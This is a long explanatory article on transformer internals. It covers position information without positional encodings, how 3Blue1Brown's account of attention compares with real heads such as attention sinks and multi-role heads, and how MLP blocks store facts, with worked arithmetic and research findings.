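One plausible but wrong explanation was that the missing position vectors made training unstable. That does seem to happen in some larger models. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding*, an informal training log, compares four runs of a billion-parameter model (NoPE is short for "no positional encoding"). Both runs without position information had a loss spike and never recovered. Changing the random seed still produced a spike in about the same place. The other two runs were much more stable. They used a little rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

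In Nanda's case, the rerun is good evidence for the simpler explanation, because MadHatter changed one word and left the position vectors out. It was only one rerun, and a smoother curve doesn't prove that the bug caused every spike. But a learning rate that rises without limit would probably cause trouble in almost any model.

A paper about this experiment would probably have reported the corrected training run and left out the spikes. The video includes them, and because the code was public, a stranger could finish the debugging. The 15 minutes this took doesn't show how long debugging usually takes, because Nanda had picked a question that would record well and wouldn't have released the session if it had been too messy. The model was also tiny and quick to retrain, whereas testing the same one-word fix on a large model could take a lot of compute.

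### What viewers did with the recording

Watching Nanda design his experiment made Garrett Baker, who was doing similar experiments, realise that he had been working without a theory of how the network did its task. He had multiplied matrices together and plotted the results, and sometimes got interesting pictures, but he didn't know what to do with them because he had no predictions to compare them with.

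Nanda only half agreed with the moral. He thought it was good to keep forming and testing hypotheses, but that this is much easier once you have what he calls "surface area" on a problem: a list of things that confuse you, some ideas that might help, and some places to look next. Sometimes you don't have that at the start. In his earlier work, he had not expected a network to do modular addition (clock-like arithmetic) with trigonometric identities, and someone too sure of another theory could have missed it. He said a valid but harder approach is to try the standard tools first without a hypothesis, then form one from what turns up.

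Nanda might never have written down this useful advice if Baker hadn't described his own mistake. The advice came from the discussion, though, so it is only partly due to the video.

Baker's one criticism was about Nanda's use of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Nanda explained the code he wrote himself, but when Copilot filled in the details, he didn't say what it had done or why he wanted that. Nanda wondered whether he should just turn it off in future videos.

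Logan Riggs watched with a group of five. They paused the video to predict what would happen next, had a lot of fun, and asked for a second part. Pausing to predict helps because a wrong prediction shows viewers what they had failed to understand. None of these comments measures how much anybody learned, though Baker did identify a habit he could change.

### An old result

Conmy, who had been a guest on Nanda's walkthrough of the Mary circuit, later added a link to the paper by Haviv and colleagues. The paper came out in March 2022, more than seven months before the video, and showed that much larger models also do well without position vectors. Nanda said he hadn't seen it until someone pointed it out on Twitter, and called it complementary to his own work.

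Transformers do seem able to work out word order without being given position information. Haviv and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text. At the largest size, the model with no position information had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for one with learned position vectors like GPT-2's. The best method they tried, ALiBi, which reduces a head's attention to tokens that are further away, scored 12.51. The model without position information was always slightly worse than the others.

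To look for position information inside the models, they then trained a probe at each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token was in. At the start of the network, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the vectors carried clear information about position, and by the middle of the network the probe did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors.

This is slower than the hand-built construction, which needs only one layer, so large models may not use anything so simple. The probe was also most accurate near the beginning of a text and less precise later, a pattern that all three proposed mechanisms would produce. For example, 1/n falls by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3, but by only 0.000004 between positions 500 and 501.

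A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a chosen point and measured the loss on the next token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, which means the model's predictions depended on word order.

Their experiments show that realistic models contain position information and that it affects the models' predictions. They did not trace the computation that produces this information, and only conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before each one. Nanda was trying to trace such a computation in a model small enough to take apart.

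Irie and colleagues had published the basic result even earlier, in 2019, after training models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without position information. According to Irie, language-modelling researchers of the time understood why this worked and often sketched the explanation on whiteboards, but the four-page paper didn't include it. Then the field grew quickly, and newcomers rediscovered the result. Irie lists several well-known papers that credit it to work from 2022 or later. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) does too, naming Haviv and colleagues as the first to discover it, although Haviv's paper cites the 2019 work.

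Irie suspects that social media played a part, because early versions of the later papers spread widely before they cited the earlier one. The explanation fits on a whiteboard, and it went unpublished for years because everyone who needed it had already seen somebody draw it. A recording of one of these discussions might have saved people some work.

### Position without positional encodings since 2022

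Researchers have since asked whether leaving out position information has advantages, such as helping models handle texts longer than any they had trained on. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. For most tasks, they trained the models on problems of length up to 20 and tested them on lengths up to 40. Overall, the models without position information performed better than those using any of four standard methods.

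Their attention patterns most resembled those of models that use T5's relative encoding, which adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens. This suggests that these models tend to learn a method based on distance rather than absolute position, though different computations can produce similar patterns.

The advantage on longer texts is small. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* calls generalization from length 20 to length 40 "extremely weak", though still slightly better than the alternatives.

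*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) goes further and finds that absolute position vectors work better, both in theory and in experiments. It attributes the disagreement to how the models were trained. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested their models with absolute encodings on later positions whose encodings had not appeared in training. The disadvantage disappears if all the encodings appear during training, as is usual for language models.

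The same paper identifies a problem with 1/n that applies to Nanda's task. To pick out the previous token, a head has to distinguish it from the one before that. As the text gets longer, the 1/n values of these two tokens get closer together and both approach zero, so the model needs larger and larger parameters to separate them. A small model that predicts the previous token perfectly in short sequences could therefore fail in long ones.

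Models without positional encoding also learn more slowly. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares two models trained on 16 billion tokens, and the one with rotary encoding had a lower loss throughout. Heads that attend to the current token or a close neighbour took longer to develop without the encoding. The causal mask supplies positional information, but a model needs time to make use of it, whereas rotary encoding provides a strong signal from the first step. The paper proposes removing the encoding after the model has benefited from it.

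*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that a transformer without position information can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, even if it attends only to a sliding window of text. A single layer with one head is enough. This doesn't contradict Irie's argument, which concerns one pass over a fixed text, because the model in this proof writes many tokens in turn and the window changes as it goes. The proof doesn't show whether training would ever find such a solution.

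According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, most models that leave out explicit position encoding do so in only some of their layers. Examples include SmolLM3, Tiny Aya and Sarvam 105B. Developers accept a weaker positional signal in the layers without it because this can make a model more reliable on long texts.

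## 3Blue1Brown's account of attention, compared with heads in trained models

Viewers need to know what an attention head does with queries and keys before they can follow Nanda's recordings. An animated video by Grant Sanderson explains these ideas and has reached far more people. Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, a ranking based on YouTube's counts, listed Sanderson's 26-minute chapter on attention with 4.4 million views in August 2026, while Nanda recalled about 5,000 views for his first walkthrough.

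The arithmetic in Sanderson and Sun's chapter is right, but heads in trained models are odder than its invented example. In the largest models, most heads seem to do almost nothing most of the time, and the heads that researchers have examined closely tend to perform several unrelated functions.

### The series since 2017

Sanderson's first lessons on neural networks came out in October and November 2017 and used a network that recognises handwritten digits. The 3Blue1Brown series resumed more than six years later, on 1 April 2024, with an overview of transformers, followed by the attention chapter on 7 April and the chapter on stored facts on 31 August. On 20 November Sanderson published a recorded talk, *Visualizing transformers and attention* (2024), and an eight-minute introduction to language models for people who want less detail.

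The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the attention video "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". He also found that Sanderson makes the animations with a software library he wrote himself and released for anyone to use. A course page at Illinois Wesleyan University recommends the transformer overview as a foundation for later videos, and Durham University's *Generative AI* guidance links to the short introduction. The overview has 11 million views, two and a half times as many as the attention chapter, so presumably many viewers stop before they reach queries and keys.

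The newest lessons belong to a series called "Compression is Intelligence". Sanderson's *Reinventing Entropy* came out on 7 June 2026, and *But what is Cross-Entropy?* followed on 16 July. In a newsletter post, Sanderson says he had only planned to explain cross-entropy, the loss that developers use to train language models. Cross-entropy takes one line of code, but the explanation grew into three parts.

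Prediction is linked to compression because a token to which a model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, so storing it takes about one bit. A model that predicts better can therefore compress text into a smaller file. Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950* retells the story from the first part, in which Shannon estimated how compressible English is by having his wife Betty repeatedly guess the next letter of a book. The chapter from 2024 is still Sanderson's account of attention, because these lessons cover what training rewards and not how a transformer works inside.

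### One head, worked by hand

The attention chapter starts with the word "mole", which has several meanings but only one vector in the embedding table. The vector for "tower" also needs to change with context. After "Eiffel", it should move towards Paris and things made of iron, and after "miniature", away from large, tall things. The most demanding example is a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". By the final layer, the vector that began as "was" has to contain whatever in the book identifies the murderer.

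Sanderson and Sun illustrate the calculation with the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" and imagine a head that lets adjectives update their nouns. The whole calculation is short enough to work through on paper if the text is only "fluffy blue creature" and each vector has two numbers, chosen here to keep the arithmetic easy.

The head multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix to get a query. Sanderson and Sun describe the query for "creature" as a question about whether any adjectives come before it. A second matrix produces a key for each token, which they describe as a potential answer. Suppose the query for "creature" is (2, 1) and the keys for the three words are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

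The head scores a query against a key by taking their dot product, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. "Creature" and "fluffy" score 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. The head then divides every score by the square root of the number of entries in a key, here √2, or about 1.41.

Next, the causal mask removes the scores of later tokens by setting them to minus infinity. This doesn't affect "creature", the last word, but it stops "blue" from using "creature". During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so if the vector for "blue" could draw on the next word, the model could copy the answer. Sanderson and Sun add that the mask matters less when the model runs as a chatbot. It still applies while the model processes a prompt, and the experiments on word order showed that a model can get information about position from it.

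Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For "creature" the three results are 16.9, 8.3 and 2.0, which sum to 27.3 before rounding, so "fluffy" gets a weight of 16.9/27.3, or 0.62. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights still add up to 1.

A third matrix gives each token a value, which is what it contributes to any token that attends to it. In this example, the first number in a value stands for fluffiness and the second for blueness.

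| Token | Key | Dot product with the query (2, 1) | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluffy | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.62 | (1, 0) |
| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.31 | (0, 1) |
| creature | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | (0, 0) |

Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (0.62, 0.31). It adds this sum to the existing vector for "creature", which now encodes that the creature is fluffy and, less strongly, that it is blue.

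### Which word attends to which?

Sanderson and Sun describe the match between these two words as "fluffy" attending to "creature". Researchers usually put it the other way round. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines an attention weight as going from the query token to the key token, so "creature" attends to "fluffy". Sanderson and Sun may have chosen their wording because the information travels from "fluffy" to "creature".

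This could confuse someone who goes on to read papers, because in the usual sense "fluffy" can't attend to "creature". "Creature" comes later, so the mask blocks it. Sanderson and Sun also lay out the weights with a column for each query, whereas papers usually use a row. The mask's triangle of zeros is therefore below the diagonal in the chapter and above it in most papers.

### Why divide by a square root?

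Sanderson and Sun say that dividing by the square root of the key dimension helps with "numerical stability", which normally means avoiding problems such as rounding errors and numbers too large for a computer to store. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), gave a different reason. They suspected that long keys would make the dot products so large that softmax would barely respond to small changes, hurting training.

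They assume the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then has variance 1, and the dot product, which sums d of them, has variance d, so its typical size is √d. GPT-3's keys have 128 entries, so a typical score is about 11.3, positive or negative.

If two tokens' scores differ by 11.3, softmax gives the higher-scoring one 99.999% of the attention. Training adjusts parameters in small steps, which barely change that weight, so it provides almost no information about whether the other token would have been a better choice. After dividing by 11.3, the scores differ by 1 and the weights are 73% and 27%, which a small step can easily change. The division matters much less with two-number vectors, where "fluffy" would get 71% of the attention without it instead of 62%.

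The original concern behind the division was whether the model could learn. "Numerical stability" is a passable summary, since the division does keep numbers in a sensible range, but it suggests a precaution against computer error.

### Counting GPT-3's attention parameters

In GPT-3, each token's vector has 12,288 numbers and each query or key has 128, so each query matrix and each key matrix has 12,288 × 128 = 1,572,864 parameters.

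A value matrix that turned one 12,288-number vector directly into another would need 150,994,944 parameters, 96 times as many as the query matrix. GPT-3 instead uses two smaller matrices, one that reduces the vector to 128 numbers and one that expands the result back to 12,288. Each head has four matrices of equal size, these two plus the query and key matrices.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
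|---|---|---|
| One head | 4 × 1,572,864 | 6,291,456 |
| One attention layer | 96 heads × 6,291,456 | 603,979,776 |
| All attention layers | 96 layers × 603,979,776 | 57,982,058,496 |

Attention uses about 58 billion parameters, a third of the model's 175 billion. With full-sized value matrices, it would need about 1.4 trillion, eight times as many as the whole model has. The smaller matrices limit each head to changing a vector within a 128-dimensional subspace of the full 12,288 dimensions.

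Besides its parameters, a head needs a score for every pair of query and key, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. But graphics chips can calculate these scores in parallel, and Sanderson and Sun think this explains much more of attention's success than any specific behaviour attention makes possible.

### What the chapter flags as invented

Sanderson and Sun distinguish the arithmetic from what a trained model does with it. They say that they invented the adjective head and that its query matrix would "(somehow)" encode the idea of looking for adjectives. They ask what this matrix does to words that are not nouns and answer, "Who knows." They also describe it as "the hope" that deeper layers pick up abstract qualities such as sentiment and tone.

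3Blue1Brown gives no such warning about the attention weights, and says that after softmax it is safe to think of each one as showing how relevant one word is to another. That is true of the head it invented as an example, but often false in trained models.

### The nearest real relatives

Researchers have found heads that do something like the one Sanderson invented. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which Elena Voita and colleagues examined a translation model. Some of its heads attended to adjacent tokens, some followed grammatical relations between words, and some focused on rare words. The grammatical heads are probably the closest match to Sanderson's example, since the link between an adjective and its noun is a grammatical relation.

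A previous-token head would be easy to mistake for 3Blue1Brown's invented head. In "a blue creature", both would attend from "creature" to "blue" and copy the colour across. They differ in "a fluffy blue creature roamed", where the invented head attends from "creature" to both "fluffy" and "blue", but a previous-token head attends only to "blue". A previous-token head also attends from "roamed" to "creature", although neither word is an adjective.

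Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. These work much less like reading than the head in the chapter's example, because they can attend to the previous token without any information about which words are nouns.

### Heads that attend to the first token

The worked example has a problem at "blue". No adjective modifies this word, but softmax still makes its attention weights add up to 1. Suppose its query is (0, 0). The two tokens it can attend to, "fluffy" and itself, both score 0, so each gets half the attention. The head then adds (0.5, 0.5) to the vector for "blue", which mixes in some fluffiness that belongs to the creature.

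Trained models commonly avoid this by attending to the first token, often a special marker that the program puts at the start of every text. We can add a marker to the example by giving it the key (−2, 2) and the value (0, 0), and changing the query for "blue" to (−2, 1). "Blue" now scores 6 with the marker, −4 with "fluffy" and −1 with itself. After scaling and softmax, "blue" gives the marker 99% of its attention, and the head adds only about (0.001, 0.007) to "blue". "Creature" still has the query (2, 1), which scores −2 with the marker and gives it less than 1% of the attention, so the head's output there barely changes.

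Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, much as above, that when no key is relevant, the attention still has to go to some token, and the first token is always available.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the value vectors plotted in the paper, the start marker's was the smallest and the apostrophe's the largest, so the head changes a vector substantially when the previous token is an apostrophe and barely changes it otherwise. The paper compares the head to an "if-else" statement in a program.

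Sinks are common. On a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to the first token, and about 80% of the model's heads form strong sinks. The chapter's grid for a model like this would probably show most of the weight in the row for the first token, which carries the least information about the creature, and comparatively little on "fluffy" and "blue". Researchers described the same pattern in 2019, before Sanderson made the video, as "null attention" and "no-op" attention.

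Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every head averages information from several tokens, and if all the heads did this at full strength in layer after layer, the tokens' vectors would become more and more alike. To test this, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the heads' attention also became more even.

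That experiment alone isn't decisive, since removing a marker the model was trained with might disrupt it for other reasons. But the theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues confirmed both predictions, using the Llama 3.1 family and models they trained themselves.

If these heads are mostly idle, removing them should do little harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that ablating heads with high sink scores consistently had minimal impact, especially in deeper layers. Sinks may still be useful, because a model may need heads that can stay idle even if it can spare some of them. Some high-scoring heads may also matter individually, since the score is an average over all the tokens in a text. A head like the one for apostrophes would score high but still matter on the few occasions when it acts.

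Some developers have tried to give heads a better way to add nothing to the output. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has a learned sink, an extra number in the softmax that absorbs attention without contributing any value. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tested the same idea in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). Some heads used the learned sink, but others still used the first token. MiniMax left the sink out of the final design because it added parameters and complexity without fully solving the problem.

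Sink tokens may also do more than absorb attention. *BOS Summary* (November 2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink "is not inert" and encodes global information that affects what the model writes. If so, the marker's value in the worked example would be small but not zero, and a head that seemed idle would be adding a little of the same information everywhere.

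### Several jobs for one head

Sanderson and Sun guessed that their query matrix might be "simultaneously trying to accomplish some other goal" with words that aren't nouns, and research published two months later suggests that this was a good guess.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles.

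For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of its 12 heads to split them into features. Each feature is a direction that divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the longer a head's slice, the more that head contributes to the feature. For each head, they took the ten features most closely tied to it and read examples of text that activated them. If the ten features had nothing obvious in common, the head presumably did more than one job.

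The 90% is an estimate based on human judgement. In a random sample of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret about 80% on average, and they warn that the sample is small and their judgement may be flawed. Counting features may also overstate how many jobs a head does. The team found hundreds of induction features, each for predicting a different token, such as "board". These features differ in what the head copies, but not in how it determines which tokens to attend to. The estimate could therefore be somewhat high, but it would have to be badly wrong for most heads to have only one job.

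The same study partly supports Sanderson's hope about deeper layers. Heads in the first four layers mostly dealt with single tokens, pairs of tokens and other simple patterns. Heads in the middle layers handled more complex grammatical and semantic groupings, such as families of related verbs. In the last layers, the features became less abstract again.

A model is harder to explain head by head when its heads have several functions each. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that switching off such a head disrupts all of its functions at once. A researcher learns that the head matters but not what it does. The problem seems to get worse in larger models, and how to separate the functions within a head is still an open research question.

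### One job for several heads

A single job can also be spread over more than one head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that the real units of attention are in superposition, much like features in MLP blocks. One head can contain parts of several units, and one unit can extend over several heads. Researchers trained a replacement for the attention layer to extract these units and found that about 25% of them were spread across multiple heads. Induction mostly happens within single heads, which may be one reason researchers found induction heads so early. Nobody has a good explanation for why some units have their own head and others don't.

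*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports more direct signs of heads working together. In the second layer of a small transformer, all the heads seemed, on average, to attend to the correct earlier token. None did so perfectly. Their attention to that token levelled off at around 0.8, and their patterns could be quite different on individual sequences.

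When the researchers sharpened one head's attention and left the other heads alone, performance often got worse. It should have improved if attending to the correct token were all that mattered. They suspect that the heads had adjusted to one another, so that the attention each gave to "wrong" tokens was useful in combination with the other heads. They call this evidence preliminary, and it conflicts with earlier work by Singh and colleagues in which the heads' contributions were simply additive.

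In Sanderson and Sun's account, each of the 96 heads in a GPT-3 layer produces its own change to a token's vector, and the model adds all the changes together. The account is right about the addition, but if heads depend on one another, some of the 96 changes may make little sense until they are combined.

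## 3Blue1Brown's account of how a model stores a fact

Most of GPT-3's parameters are in its MLP blocks, and the chapter "How might LLMs store facts" gives an example of what they might do. If a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", training must have stored that association somewhere in its parameters. Sanderson and Sun show how a single neuron could hold it.

The example comes from Google DeepMind researchers, who had used athletes and their sports to study a real model. A conversation with Nanda, who led that research, also inspired the video's layout. But eight months before the video came out, Nanda's team had tested and rejected a more elaborate version of the mechanism it presents. The video is more reliable on where models look up facts than on how they do it.

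### A neuron for Michael Jordan

Each row of an MLP block's first matrix has as many entries as a token's vector, so multiplying the matrix by the vector means taking the dot product of each row with the vector.

In Sanderson and Sun's example, one direction, M, stands for the first name Michael, and another, J, for the last name Jordan. A token's vector E has a dot product of 1 with M if it encodes that first name, and 0 if it doesn't. They set one row of the matrix to M + J. The dot product of that row with E is then M·E + J·E, which is 2 if E encodes the full name Michael Jordan and 1 if it encodes only one of the two names.

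The block adds a number called a bias, in this case −1, to each result. It then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Name | M·E | J·E | Total with the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The result is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both names are present. Without ReLU, the neuron would have a value of −1 for every token unrelated to either name (the last row of the table), and the block would subtract the basketball direction from all of their vectors.

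The second matrix has one column for each neuron. The block multiplies each column by its neuron's value and adds the results to the token's vector. If this neuron's column is the direction for basketball, the neuron adds that direction only to the vector for Michael Jordan. Sanderson and Sun note that the column could also include other things associated with Jordan, such as the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

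### What the example assumes

Sanderson and Sun assume that the model has nearly perpendicular directions for Michael, Jordan and basketball, and that training has produced this particular row, bias and column. They also assume that an earlier attention block has copied "Michael" into the vector for "Jordan", because an MLP block processes each token separately. For simplicity, they use ReLU, though many models use a smoother function called GELU.

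3Blue1Brown also sets aside dot products larger than 1. This matters because if the vector for Michael Phelps had a dot product of 2 with M, the total would be 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the neuron would add the basketball direction to a swimmer's vector.

Near the end, the chapter separates the mathematics from the speculation. The first matrix does compare a vector with a set of directions, and active neurons do add their columns to the result. But the chapter says that few real neurons represent a single thing as clearly as the one for Michael Jordan in its example.

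In the video, Sanderson and Sun make this admission about seventeen and a half minutes in, three minutes after the example ends. Viewers get some warning earlier, when the narration calls the example a "toy example" and says a block could store a fact this way "at least in principle". The text version leaves out both phrases.

### Counting the MLP parameters

GPT-3's first MLP matrix has 49,152 rows, four times the length of a token's vector. The second matrix is the same size, with rows and columns swapped. The parameter count below leaves out the biases, which add very little.

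| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 49,152 × 12,288 | 603,979,776 |
| One MLP block | 2 matrices | 1,207,959,552 |
| All MLP blocks | 96 blocks | 115,964,116,992 |

The total of about 116 billion parameters is exactly twice the attention total. The embedding table and the final matrix add another 1.2 billion, bringing the model to 175 billion.

The Michael Jordan neuron's row and column would use 24,576 parameters to recognise one person. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and Nanda's team guesses that a model of that size stores more facts than it has neurons. Giving each person a neuron would therefore be wasteful, even if one column could hold several facts.

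### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain factual recall neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model from EleutherAI, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. They chose athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

In the second post of the series, Google DeepMind describes three stages. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks in the next five layers then turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple probe can read the sport. Much later, heads at the end of the prompt attend back to the name and copy the sport. One head in layer 16 does much of this copying.

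The researchers tested this account by simplifying the model. Replacing the last stage with a probe made from that head's parameters lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention after the first two layers and stopped after the five MLP blocks, accuracy was still 85%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The sport was also readable when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks it up whether or not it is needed to continue the text.

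These results support much of the chapter's outline. Attention brings the two names together, and five MLP blocks then add the sport to the vector for the last name. It was harder to work out how those blocks match names to sports.

### Two explanations that failed

In the third post, Google DeepMind writes the chapter's formula as ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) and calls it "literally an AND gate". Because a separate neuron for each athlete would involve no superposition, the team tested a version in which athletes share neurons. One neuron might respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It would also respond to "Tim Jordan" and "Michael Duncan", but each athlete would activate several neurons, whose errors would involve different names and mostly cancel out.

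The researchers tested whether all five blocks could work side by side, each reading the name directly, as this account implies. They cut the connections between pairs of blocks by replacing what one sends to the other with its average. Performance dropped significantly, so later blocks depend on the results of earlier ones.

The shared-neuron theory also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, like the chapter's column for basketball, the Bulls and the number 23. The team found nine facts about Jordan that the model could recall, then ablated neurons one at a time to see how recall of each fact changed. A neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

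Another test measured how much of the AND comes from a neuron's own nonlinear function. It adds the neuron's value for Michael Jordan to its value for people with neither name, then subtracts its values for people who share only one of the names. For the chapter's neuron, this gives 1 + (−1) − 0 − 0 = 0 before ReLU and 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1 after it, so ReLU produces the entire AND. In Pythia, the nonlinear functions of the neurons that feed the main sport-copying head produced only about 23% of the AND for the median athlete, so most of it was already present in those neurons' inputs. The team warns that this experiment is complicated and involved many subjective choices, but its result agrees with those of the other two experiments.

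The researchers then considered whether the early blocks scramble each name so that it no longer resembles similar names, and later blocks attach the sport. Scrambling would be useful because sharing a first name with Michael Jordan doesn't make someone more likely to play basketball. If the early blocks only scrambled the names, a probe should do no better than chance until the later blocks. But the probe was already right for about half the athletes using the name tokens alone, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from there.

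Some scrambling happens. If a block only added the effects of the two names, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the blocks went 60–70% of the way to breaking this pattern, compared with 20–40% for blocks with shuffled parameters. Training therefore seems to encourage scrambling, but the team couldn't find a good test of a theory in which scrambling and lookup overlap.

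The team did find one striking neuron, which responds to baseball players. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it represents a sport rather than a person, and it responds to apparently unrelated text, such as the first word of "External Links".

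The third post says the team "mostly failed" at its ambitious goal. Nanda writes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* that the mechanism "seems cursed and complex". The researchers essentially gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work.

They came to suspect there was little more to find. The Mary and John sentence has a rule, to output the name that occurs only once, and training can build a circuit around it. But no rule connects the name Tim Duncan to basketball, so the model has to memorise each athlete, and nothing in training particularly favours doing this in a way that people can follow.

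### Eight athletes and six neurons

A small version of the problem shows that a trained network can be very different from a sensible design. The network receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names, and must recognise the pairs that belong to famous athletes. A design with one neuron per athlete, as in the chapter, would need eight neurons.

A hand-built network can do it with six neurons by sharing them among athletes. Each neuron responds to four athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. One neuron computes ReLU(Babe + Serena + Peyton + Lionel + Ruth + Williams + Manning + Messi − 1), where each name is 1 if present and 0 if not. It outputs 1 for "Babe Ruth", but also for the mismatched name "Peyton Ruth".

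The network corrects this mistake by adding up the activations of all six neurons and subtracting 2.5. Peyton Manning activates three neurons and scores 0.5, which counts as famous. Peyton Ruth activates two and scores −0.5, which doesn't. This method saves more neurons as the number of athletes grows, and 64 athletes need only 12 neurons. It is close to the shared-neuron theory that failed in Pythia, so a network could work the way that theory describes, even if Pythia doesn't.

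When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, only a couple of its neurons worked this way. The others used a method the researchers hadn't anticipated. Each first name gets a score, and the matching last name gets the opposite score. For example, Babe could be +1 and Ruth −1, with Peyton +2 and Manning −2. A correct pair adds up to 0, while Peyton Ruth gives 2 − 1 = 1, which counts against the pair. One neuron detects positive totals and another detects negative ones, so two neurons can handle any number of athletes, as long as no two share a first or last name.

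This trick couldn't replace the Michael Jordan neuron because every famous athlete produces the same 0, which doesn't indicate who the athlete is or which sport to add. Still, training produced a mixture of methods even on a task with eight names and a neat solution. The five blocks in Pythia each have about 10,000 neurons and also do many other things.

Other researchers have built larger memories by hand. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say it is still unclear how trained models store facts, and instead construct MLP blocks that hold facts they have chosen. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an explicit recipe for such blocks and use it to explain why language models can store facts at the best rate that information theory allows. Both groups, like Sanderson and Sun, know exactly how their facts are stored because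 they put them there. Training could still produce a different arrangement that is just as efficient.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers can also ask where a model stores a fact without explaining individual neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the model's internal vectors. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one of the saved vectors. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector must have carried relevant information.

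Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. This fits what the Google DeepMind team later found in Pythia.

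Meng and colleagues then edited facts by changing the second matrix of one MLP block, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. They identified a subject by the whole pattern of neurons it activates. In the simplest case, the edit changes each neuron's column in proportion to how active that neuron is. Only the Michael Jordan neuron matters in the chapter's example, so one column would change, but in a real model the edit spreads over many columns. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

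A successful edit does not show that the model stores the fact in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If edits worked by changing the place where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for facts that causal tracing places there. In most layers there was almost no relationship, and in layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

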